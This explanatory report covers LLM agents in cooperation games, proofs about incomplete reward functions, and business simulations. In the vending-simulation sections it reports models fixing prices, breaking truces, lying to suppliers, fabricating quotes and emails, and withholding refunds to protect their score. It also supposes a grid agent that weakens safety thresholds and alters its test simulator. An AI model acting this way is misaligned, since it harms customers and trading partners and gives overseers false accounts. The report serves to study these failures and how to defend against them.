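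Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, later tried to make agents look further ahead by adding statements from a psychological questionnaire to the prompt, such as one expressing a willingness to give up immediate well-being for future outcomes. Agents given these statements took longer to exhaust a shared resource, and groups with more of these agents earned more. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting the model's internal activations.

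*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) introduced MoralSim, which places language models in prisoner's dilemma and public goods games where profit conflicts with an ethical norm. No model acted morally throughout, and behaviour varied with the game and the moral framing.

A group may also have to give something up now to avoid a loss that might never happen. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability $p$. If each player contributes a fair share of 20, the group meets the target and each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average. The group therefore does best to contribute nothing when $p$ is below 0.5 and to meet the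 target when $p$ is above 0.5.

The researchers tested groups of identical models at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1:

| Model | Units contributed at zero risk | Groups reaching the target | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

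The best possible average payoff is 25.5. Apart from Grok, the models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, and only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped when there was no risk at all. Contributing at zero risk costs the player and helps nobody, so neither caution nor kindness can explain it. Dividing the target by six seems to be a habit that the models fall back on whatever the stakes. Grok's groups reached the target early and kept paying. (The prompt didn't show the running total, so Grok may have miscounted.)

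Qwen3-235B contributed steadily for nine rounds and then almost always stopped in the tenth, whether or not the group still needed its contribution. One such player can make a group miss the target if the others contribute exactly their fair share. Only 11 of 30 groups with five Gemini players and one Qwen3-235B reached the target, whereas all-Gemini groups always did. Groups of Claude or Grok, which contributed a little or a lot more than their fair share, could absorb the shortfall.

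### Changing the values of some or all members

These experiments compared different models. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the values of agents that all ran on GPT-4o. In its simulated community, CIVA, 25 agents choose workplaces, share what each workplace produces and die if they run out of resources. They can also talk, give gifts and attack each other. Prompts strengthened or weakened one value at a time, from a standard list of ten in social psychology.

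Weakening benevolence or security soon led the population to collapse, and strengthening power kept the population low. Changing conformity made almost no difference, while weakening tradition let the population boom before it settled. Outcomes changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents had weaker benevolence, so a community average can hide how close the community is to failing.

Which values rank highest depends on the objective. Strengthening tradition slightly reduced the population but increased cooperation and spread resources more equally. Strengthening benevolence improved stability but slightly lowered output per agent, and flattery also increased. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity in CIVA makes cooperative values unusually important, and that the model they used to label behaviour may share the agents' biases.

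Nobody can set the values of every agent in an open market, so it matters whether a few cooperative agents can influence the rest. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members argue in turn and then vote on their team's move. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperation and placed this "seed" agent among four untrained copies. The cooperation rate rose from 24.8% to 62.2%.

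Part of the increase came from the seed's own vote, but most came from its arguments, since teams cooperated 38% of the time when the seed could announce its vote but give no reasons. Teams with three seeds reached 100% cooperation, and still cooperated 82.5% of the time after untrained agents replaced the seeds.

Persuasion works just as well against cooperation. One seed that Hsing and colleagues trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%. For the cooperative seeds, they chose training examples in which the agent cooperated whatever the other team did, and they removed any reasoning based on retaliation. A team that follows such a seed may therefore keep cooperating with opponents that exploit it.

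Seeds had much less influence where agents dealt with each other in private. In Sugarscape, 100 agents trade sugar and spice in pairs and starve if they run out of either. Trades between untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no seeds, 30.2% when seeds made up 40% of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. The study's headline trade success rate of 91.5% comes from a population in which every agent was trained, so it doesn't measure influence on others. A shop that deals with its suppliers one at a time is more like Sugarscape than like a team debate.

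### Why the results disagree

The stated goal accounts for some of the differences. When Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in prisoner's dilemmas, it cooperated 97% of the time as first mover, but in CoopEval, where it was told to maximise its own points, it cooperated only about half the time. Those games also differed in other ways, so Huynh and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison: they added a single statement that only the player's own cash mattered. At zero risk, this reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 18.0 to 0.3 units and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. At a risk of 10%, both still contributed about 20 units, even though contributing lowers the expected payoff at that risk. Between risks of 10% and 90%, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed its contribution substantially, from 7.7 to 20.1 units.

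The payoffs affect cooperation even when the model, the prompt style and the memory stay the same. With 80 past rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma but only 9.5% of the time in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also saw the best results in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that it appears often in the models' training data. A test that uses only this game probably makes agents look more cooperative than they are.

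CoopEval found that the number of past rounds agents could see made no difference in repeated play. This doesn't necessarily contradict the memory curse, because CoopEval compared windows of two, three and four rounds, and most of the decline that Liu and colleagues saw came with longer windows. At a continuation probability of 0.8, games also last only five rounds on average, which is too short for a long run of mutual retaliation.

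Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models selfish. Reasoning reduced cooperation in the memory experiments, and SODE's reasoning models were short-sighted, but in CoopEval the newer models defected in single rounds with or without reasoning. SODE compared only five models from different developers, each with at most 12 billion parameters, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. What a model reasons about seems to matter more than whether it reasons, given how much one sentence about later rounds changed Qwen3-8B's behavior.

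Selecting models by payoff also had opposite effects in different experiments. In the collective-risk game, all six players face the same loss, so whoever contributes least always does best within the group. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90%, only 47% of groups reached the target, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. When a population of 30 mixed between groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because players in successful groups could outcompete those in failed ones. CoopEval's simulation compares average payoffs across a population, and its arrangements also make cooperation profitable.

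### From games to deployed agents

An agent's cooperation rate in one of these games doesn't predict how often it will honour invoices. The prompts state the moves and payoffs in a few lines, while a deployed agent has to work out how much it would gain by squeezing a supplier and whether the supplier would notice. It also has tools, other instructions and an owner who may step in. Simulated businesses are closer to real deployment, but they make it harder to say what the best decision would have been.

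Games are more useful for finding agents that don't respond to their circumstances. An agent that has paid fifty similar invoices may be paying out of habit, so its owner could test it on cases where the supplier is retiring, has started shipping substandard goods or has made one honest mistake. If the agent does the same thing every time, its payment record isn't evidence of good judgement.

Asking an agent about its strategy is no substitute for observing how it plays. In the collective-risk game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when researchers asked which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but then contributed the same amount as before.

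The comparison between arrangements may carry over to real trade better than the rates do. If an agent has to deal with strangers, the evidence favours enforceable terms, such as a deposit that the cheated side keeps, over a long list of reviews that the agent must interpret. Such terms also hold two parties to a bargain against their customers, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same arrangements could support collusion.

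## What happens when the value function leaves something out?

If neither the shop's agent nor the supplier's agent includes customers in its value function, harming customers doesn't lower either agent's score. An agent might then ignore customers, which would often do little damage. It could do more damage by exploiting them, because raising prices or cutting quality helps with the objectives it does include.

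Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this happens in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The agent's score counts only some of them, so it is a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what the person wants. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its score.

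### A score that counts two things out of four

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. The higher an attribute already is, the more of the others the platform must give up to raise it further. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5.

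Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers score the agent on revenue and engagement alone. Suppose the platform starts with 1 on each of these and 7 on each of the other two, and the agent raises the two scored attributes together:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Agent's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
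| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent does a lot of good at first. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees enough resources to raise revenue from 1 to 3.7, because the platform had plenty of diversity and hardly any revenue. By the last row, the agent is giving up one point each of diversity and well-being to gain 0.07 each in revenue and engagement. Its score rises throughout, so designers who watch only the score won't see when the trades start doing more harm than good.

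This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but not later. A flawed measure can therefore look reliable in a short trial.

### How large the loss can get

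By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, every unscored attribute ends at its minimum if the agent's changes settle down. If diversity were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so its changes wouldn't have settled down yet. This happens even though the value function doesn't reward lowering diversity itself. The result may be tolerable if the minimum isn't very low.

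Theorem 2 gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Suppose that a profit of $p$ pounds costs people outside the deal $0.05p^2$ pounds. A profit of £10 does £5 of harm, which leaves a net benefit of £5, the highest possible. At £20 the harm cancels the profit, and at £100 the net loss is £400. An agent that counts only profit would still keep increasing it, because its value function leaves out the harm.

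One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad on balance. (Formally, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set.) The example meets this condition because each pound of profit does more harm than the last. If every pound cost outsiders a constant 50p, more profit would always be better on balance, even though the score omits them.

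The other condition is that some unscored attribute can fall far enough. If something stopped the harm at £30, profit would stop at about £24.50 and the net loss at about £5.50. When both conditions hold, the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the score leaves out and however the agent optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, some incomplete score doesn't guarantee such a loss.

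They present the content platform as a case of Theorem 2, but it doesn't fit well. Because the constraint squares each attribute, a value of −3 uses up as much of the limit as a value of 3, so the agent gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. The designers' value therefore stops falling at 14.1. It could fall indefinitely only if further cuts kept freeing up room under the constraint.

An omission can do harm even when nothing competes for resources. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) covers agents with several actions that are equally good under an incomplete reward. If two couriers charge the same and one pollutes less, an agent that counts only price may pick the dirtier one. The harm is usually smaller than when there is competition for resources, because the agent has no incentive to seek out pollution, and a tie-break in favor of the cleaner courier would fix it.

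### Trust and outsiders as the likely omissions

The shop's value function is likely to omit trust and harm to outsiders because, unlike money, they don't appear on invoices. Theorem 2 is a greater worry for the outsiders. A forecast of the shop's long-run profit already includes the deals that trust brings, and the shop's loss from destroying a supplier's trust is limited because the supplier can leave only once. People outside the deal can't end it by leaving, so their losses may continue for as long as the trade is profitable.

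The obvious repair, adding points for trust, can create a new problem because trust matters to the shop largely as a means to good trade. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can badly distort behaviour. In its main example, an agent gets a small reward for every step it stays at an intermediate goal. It earns more on average by staying there than by going on to the real goal, so it stays. A shop's agent that gets points for friendly messages might similarly keep sending them to its supplier and put off placing orders.

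### Paying for one task among several

Economists encountered this problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what the tests measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right. In their model of a home renovation, the contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the owner can't. The job is worth nothing if the contractor takes no care. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so the contractor attends only to speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind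 risk.

The result assumes that the contractor finds an hour of either task equally tiring, and that he or she is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task does less damage and may even help.

The same reasoning applies to cooperation. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that it would be dangerous to reward individual projects when people split their time between their own projects and a team's, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the team. As alternatives to weaker rewards, they suggest that an employer can restrict competing activities, or give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The shop could let one agent hunt for low prices and leave supplier relations to a second agent or a person.

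*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the lesson to AI. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but they can't reliably reward it for making room for other drivers. They may have to reward speed less than they could, so that the less reliable reward still affects how the car drives. Sometimes it is best to leave a measurable outcome out of the reward altogether.

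The fixed wage is harder to transfer to artificial agents. A contractor on a fixed wage still has a conscience and some pride in the work, while an agent that learns only from rewards has no reason to do unrewarded work. A language-model agent may be closer to the contractor because it brings tendencies from its general training, but the result depends on how good those tendencies are.

### Why not write everything down?

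Legal scholars and economists have long known that people can't write complete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties surely didn't intend to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Drafters leave gaps because they don't think of every case, decide that covering a case isn't worth the effort, or know that no court could verify a term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons, so misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

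Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps. Suppose someone is paid for each box they carry across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round it. Courts and custom supply an implied term against breaking things, and the worker expects to lose money, reputation or peace of mind by ignoring it. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can consult outside norms as the worker does, though they don't show how to build one.

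They also suggest widening the reward to include the results of the larger activity the agent is part of, which they compare to selling a firm to its manager. An agent that tags photographs for a social network might be scored on user numbers and bad publicity as well as on accuracy. This would catch harms that eventually hurt the network's business, but it wouldn't help outsiders who never complain.

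### Limiting impact and updating the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies in their own model. The first is to forbid the agent from changing any unscored attribute. If diversity and well-being stay where they are, every gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. Suppose the platform starts with 1 on each scored attribute and 6 on each unscored one, which uses 74 of the 100. The agent can raise revenue and engagement to 3.7 each, and the designers' total rises from 14 to 19.5.

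From the earlier starting point of 1, 1, 7 and 7, though, the agent can't do anything, because the platform has no spare resources and every useful trade requires lowering some attribute. The remedy also assumes that the agent can leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Penalising all change is one way to approximate this, but it has its own problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares whether the agent breaks the vase.

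The second remedy is for the person to check the results at regular intervals and either revise the score or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing without further assumptions, since the agent might wreck an unscored attribute for a negligible gain before the next check, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an unscored attribute only as much as it must to raise a scored one.

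With such an agent, the person should score the attributes where a little more of the limited resource does the most good. On the platform, these are the attributes with the lowest values, so revenue and engagement are the right choice at the start. Over a small enough change, any rise in the score is a real improvement. Once all four attributes reach 5, no pair is a better choice than any other, and the designers should stop the agent.

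Updating alone doesn't always lead to the best state. If the attributes stand at 3, 3, 3 and 8.5, for a total of 17.5, an agent scored on two of the low ones might take resources from the third instead of the high one, which would lower the total. The person can solve this by combining the remedies. They score the agent on one low attribute and the high one, hold the other two fixed, and then repeat with new pairs. This leads to the best state if the person's utility is concave and the resource limit is convex.

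Updating also requires that the agent changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks it, that the agent doesn't obstruct revisions, and that the person can observe what the score omits. The shop's owner can call the supplier once a month to ask how things are going, but will find it much harder to learn how the agent's deals affect people the owner has never met. Updating is therefore a better remedy when the score omits trust than when it omits harm to outsiders.

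### The right list with the wrong weights

Leaving an attribute out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so a rough guess at the weight might seem enough. On the content platform it often is. With a weight of 1 on revenue and engagement, the designers' total depends on the weight that the agent gives to diversity and well-being:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Value to the designers |
|---|---|
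| 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 20.0 |

Giving the omitted objective half its correct weight recovers most of the loss. But a large enough error in the weights can do more damage than leaving an objective out. With a weight of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the other objectives, the total is only 10.3, even though the score includes every objective.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version. They show that every Pareto-optimal state is the optimum of some score that increases in every attribute, so including every attribute in the score guarantees only a Pareto-optimal result. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely. They were responding in part to Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell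 had considered only scores with missing attributes.

Agreeing with its operators in most cases doesn't make an agent safe either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches, which gives four possible states. The agent's values match the operators' in three of them, but it gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. A test on random states would show 75% agreement, yet the agent would cause the crash every time if it maximised its value.

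These proofs establish that bad scores exist. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, the proofs don't show how often training would produce one, and some of the scores in them are quite unnatural.

### How much information a safe value function needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) drop the list of attributes and ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. They study "consequentialist" value functions, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward are harmless. Marklund and colleagues think earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, leaves unclear whether dangerous cases are easy to avoid.

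In this model, a result is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is set by an agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The lower baseline is set by a highly capable agent that pursues a random goal. It does far worse because its skill lets it rearrange the world to suit that goal.

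Their main theorem says that for the agent to stay above the threshold, its value function must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\; d$$

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome if it tries, taken for the most attainable outcome. The other factor, $d$, measures how far the threshold lies above what a random goal would achieve. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by $p$ reflects the need for contingency plans, since the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that at least one is likely to be possible.

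Whether this requirement is practical depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, a random goal achieves about 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues consider far rarer safe outcomes. As an illustration rather than a measurement, they suggest that for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

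The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns it is bad to cheat one supplier would learn nothing about cheating the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The bound may then be just as large if similar outcomes can be reached in the same circumstances. Real preferences probably generalise more widely, and Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

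One example of the danger is a hypothetical agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

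Limiting the agent's capability can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a value function with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' law. The same effect appears on the content platform, where the total reaches 20 before falling. Cross and colleagues recommend similar restraint, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the top one. The theorem proves only that a right amount of restraint exists, not how to find it.

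This is consistent with the case for updating the score, because Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to a value function that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They regard continual updating as a promising way to avoid the bound but don't analyse it. They also leave open how far the result applies to the many systems that stop learning before deployment, because these may not be maximising anything once they are in use.

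## How can agents game a score that rewards cooperation or profit?

Real businesses use their bank balance as a score, but it leaves out other people's losses. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has had dozens of language models run a simulated business, scored only on its final balance. The models' emails and written reasoning contain several kinds of gaming, which need different defences.

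### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The model finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others deliver late or go out of business. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the model can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the prompt, only the model's final bank balance counts.

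In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales.

Models found early on that they could escape a price war by fixing prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later, denied doing so. Opus 4.8, tested in May 2026, still fixed prices at times, but Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception.

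Claude Fable 5 partly reversed that improvement in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference. In one run it called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization".

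In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) describes how Opus 5 once promised Kimi K3 a pact for the whole year, broke it after 12 days and did not admit it for another week. Another time, Opus 5 proposed by email to end the price war while planning further price cuts on its most profitable products.

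Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the models tested in September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. It told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had requested but not received, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes.

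### Did the misconduct pay?

These are average balances for models playing alone:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes; joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |
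| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted a cartel |

Astra had the highest balance and never lied, so a model doesn't need deception to do well. But GPT-6 Sol's balance was $1,087 lower, which is about the margin of error on Astra's figure, and the model cost about an eighth as much to run. In September's Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three deceived suppliers, so that ranking doesn't show whether deception helped.

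Opus 5's $11,182 comes from solo runs, where it had no rivals to betray, so TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) can't be right to link that figure to its broken truces. In the July Arena games, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Sol paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. If both totals cover the same six games, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game by refunding less, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance.

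The $1,947 drop in the average result from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 doesn't show how much a model loses by giving up cartels, because both averages come from solo play and the difference is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's result. Fable 5 was the only model to initiate collusion in its Arena games, and it finished behind both rivals. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, but it earned less mainly because it bargained badly, left its machine half empty and fell for scams.

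Individual lies were profitable. The false quote of $1.00 saved Opus 5.5 up to 35 cents a can, or $350 on a thousand cans. In July, Opus 5 got 72 free units from a supplier by falsely claiming that it had opened a box and found the wrong items. It is harder to tell whether lying is profitable over a whole year, because the models also differ in skill. A better test would be to run the same model many times with and without an instruction to be honest.

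The evidence is limited in other ways too. Each September model had only six solo runs and four Arena games. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so the count is probably too low. The models also often knew that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real, while Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected a penalty. This awareness might make a model behave worse or better than it would in a real shop.

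### Promises that an agent doesn't mean to keep

Opus 5.5 stopped colluding but kept lying to suppliers, so a designer can't assume that fixing one kind of misconduct fixes the others. Feigned cooperation works because a partner changes its behavior in response to a promise it can't yet test.

Suppose two machines sell cans that cost them $1.00 each. Customers buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are the same. When both charge $1.20, they sell 100 cans a day in total and earn $10 each. At $2.00, they sell 80 and earn $40 each. An agent that promises to charge $2.00 and then charges $1.99 sells all 80 cans and earns about $79. Without the promise, the rival would have had no reason to raise its price.

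If the rival notices after a week and both go back to $1.20, the cheat is $274 ahead. From then on it earns $30 a day less than it would have under the agreement, so it loses its lead after about nine days. A Vending-Bench year has a known last day, so an agent has little reason to keep a promise near the end.

An agent can fool a designer's score in the same way. If the score counted agreements reached, Opus 5 would get credit for all 11 truces it later broke. The designer can instead score agents by comparing the prices they charge with the prices they promised. Agents can also put down deposits, which a partner keeps if it is cheated. In the example, a deposit has to exceed $274 if inspections are weekly, but only $39 if they are daily. The designer has to pay either for frequent inspections or for tying up more money in deposits, and also for someone to settle disputes. An honest agent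 may also lose its deposit over a pricing mistake.

### New names and false ratings

A public record of broken promises can replace some of those deposits, unless a cheat can get a new name. In the earlier example, a shop in good standing earns 2 a week and can earn 3 once by squeezing a supplier. If it can then register under a new name for free, and suppliers treat newcomers like established customers, it can earn 3 every week by squeezing a different supplier each time.

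Suppliers can defend themselves by giving newcomers worse terms at first, such as payment in advance. Suppose a newcomer earns only 1 a week during this trial period, and the shop's weekly discount factor is 0.9. A one-week trial reduces the value of a new name by 0.9, which is less than the 1 the shop gains by squeezing. A two-week trial reduces it by 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the shop earns more by keeping its old name and paying its bills. Honest newcomers also have to go through the trial, and some may decide not to enter the market.

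A shop can also hide a bad record by inventing customers who rate it well. If it has four good ratings and six bad ones, twenty false good ratings raise its share of good ratings from 40% to 80% (24 out of 30). A platform can accept ratings only from completed purchases, so that each false rating requires a real transaction. If the platform keeps a fee of £1 per purchase, the twenty ratings cost the shop £20, which may still be worth paying. The rule also blocks ratings from people with genuine information, such as a supplier that refused a deal after spotting a forged document, and it doesn't stop a rival from buying something cheap to leave a bad rating.

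In the July Arena games, the models knew their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. So a rival couldn't use anything it might have known about Opus 5's reputation.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Deposits and reliable records can also help agreements last when they ought to fail, such as one between the two vending machines to raise their price from $1.20 to $2.00. The machines gain $60 a day between them, while the 80 customers who still buy a can pay $64 more in total. Another 20 customers go without. If the value they place on a can is spread evenly between $1.20 and $2.00, they lose another $8 in total. Customers then lose $72 a day, which is $12 more than the sellers gain.

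This would count as a success under a score based on the two sellers' joint profit or one that counts kept promises. "More cooperation" is therefore an unsafe target unless the score also counts the people the cooperation affects. The effect on customers also matters when judging the 11 broken truces. Opus 5 deceived its rivals, but breaking a truce that had kept prices high probably helped customers. An agent trained to keep every agreement would have kept those prices high.

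Including customers in the value function helps only if their losses have enough weight. One seller gains $30 a day from the price agreement, while the customers lose $72. A seller that counts their losses will refuse the agreement only if it gives those losses a weight above 30/72, or about 0.42. It also has to estimate the losses, because they don't appear in its accounts.

A ban on price agreements removes the need for that estimate, but an agent may look for a way around the ban. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law. It later proposed that the machines divide up the product lines instead, and reasoned that this wouldn't be anticompetitive. As a wholesaler, it offered bulk discounts to buyers that kept to agreed retail prices. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and repeatedly reported it to the simulated management, which sent the same automatic reply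 each time and did nothing. A ban broad enough to cover all these arrangements might also stop harmless ones, such as sharing a delivery van.

Pricing programs can collude without sending each other messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning algorithms repeatedly set prices against each other, and the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of retaliation discourages price cuts, just as it keeps a patient shop honest with its supplier. A regulator who checked only sellers' emails would miss this collusion, while a rule against high prices could also penalise sellers whose costs had risen.

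### Taking advantage of a generous partner

An agent known to forgive mistakes or accept complaints without proof gives others a reason to fake them. The supplier that sent Opus 5 the 72 free units relied only on the agent's word, even though a software agent can't physically inspect a delivery.

Suppose a supplier replaces any order that a customer reports as wrong, at a cost of $50 per replacement. If two orders in a hundred are wrong, the policy costs $100 per hundred orders. Ten false claims would raise that to $600. Checking a claim against the courier's records takes $5 of staff time. If every claim is honest, the checks waste $10 per hundred orders, but stopping a single false claim avoids a $50 replacement.

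Honest customers have to wait longer under this system, and some will lose valid claims because the records are incomplete. The supplier also has to get its evidence from someone other than the customer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fabricated confirmation emails in Vending-Bench 2, according to *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a Russian news report. The model also reasoned that it should ignore a refund request for a defective item because paying would lower its score.

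Agents can also be victims. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". GPT-5.1, an older model, paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Gullible agents like these can use a similar defence to generous ones. They can start with a small order and pay more in advance only after goods have arrived, although they will then miss some bulk discounts from honest suppliers.

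### Exaggerating to a system that combines preferences

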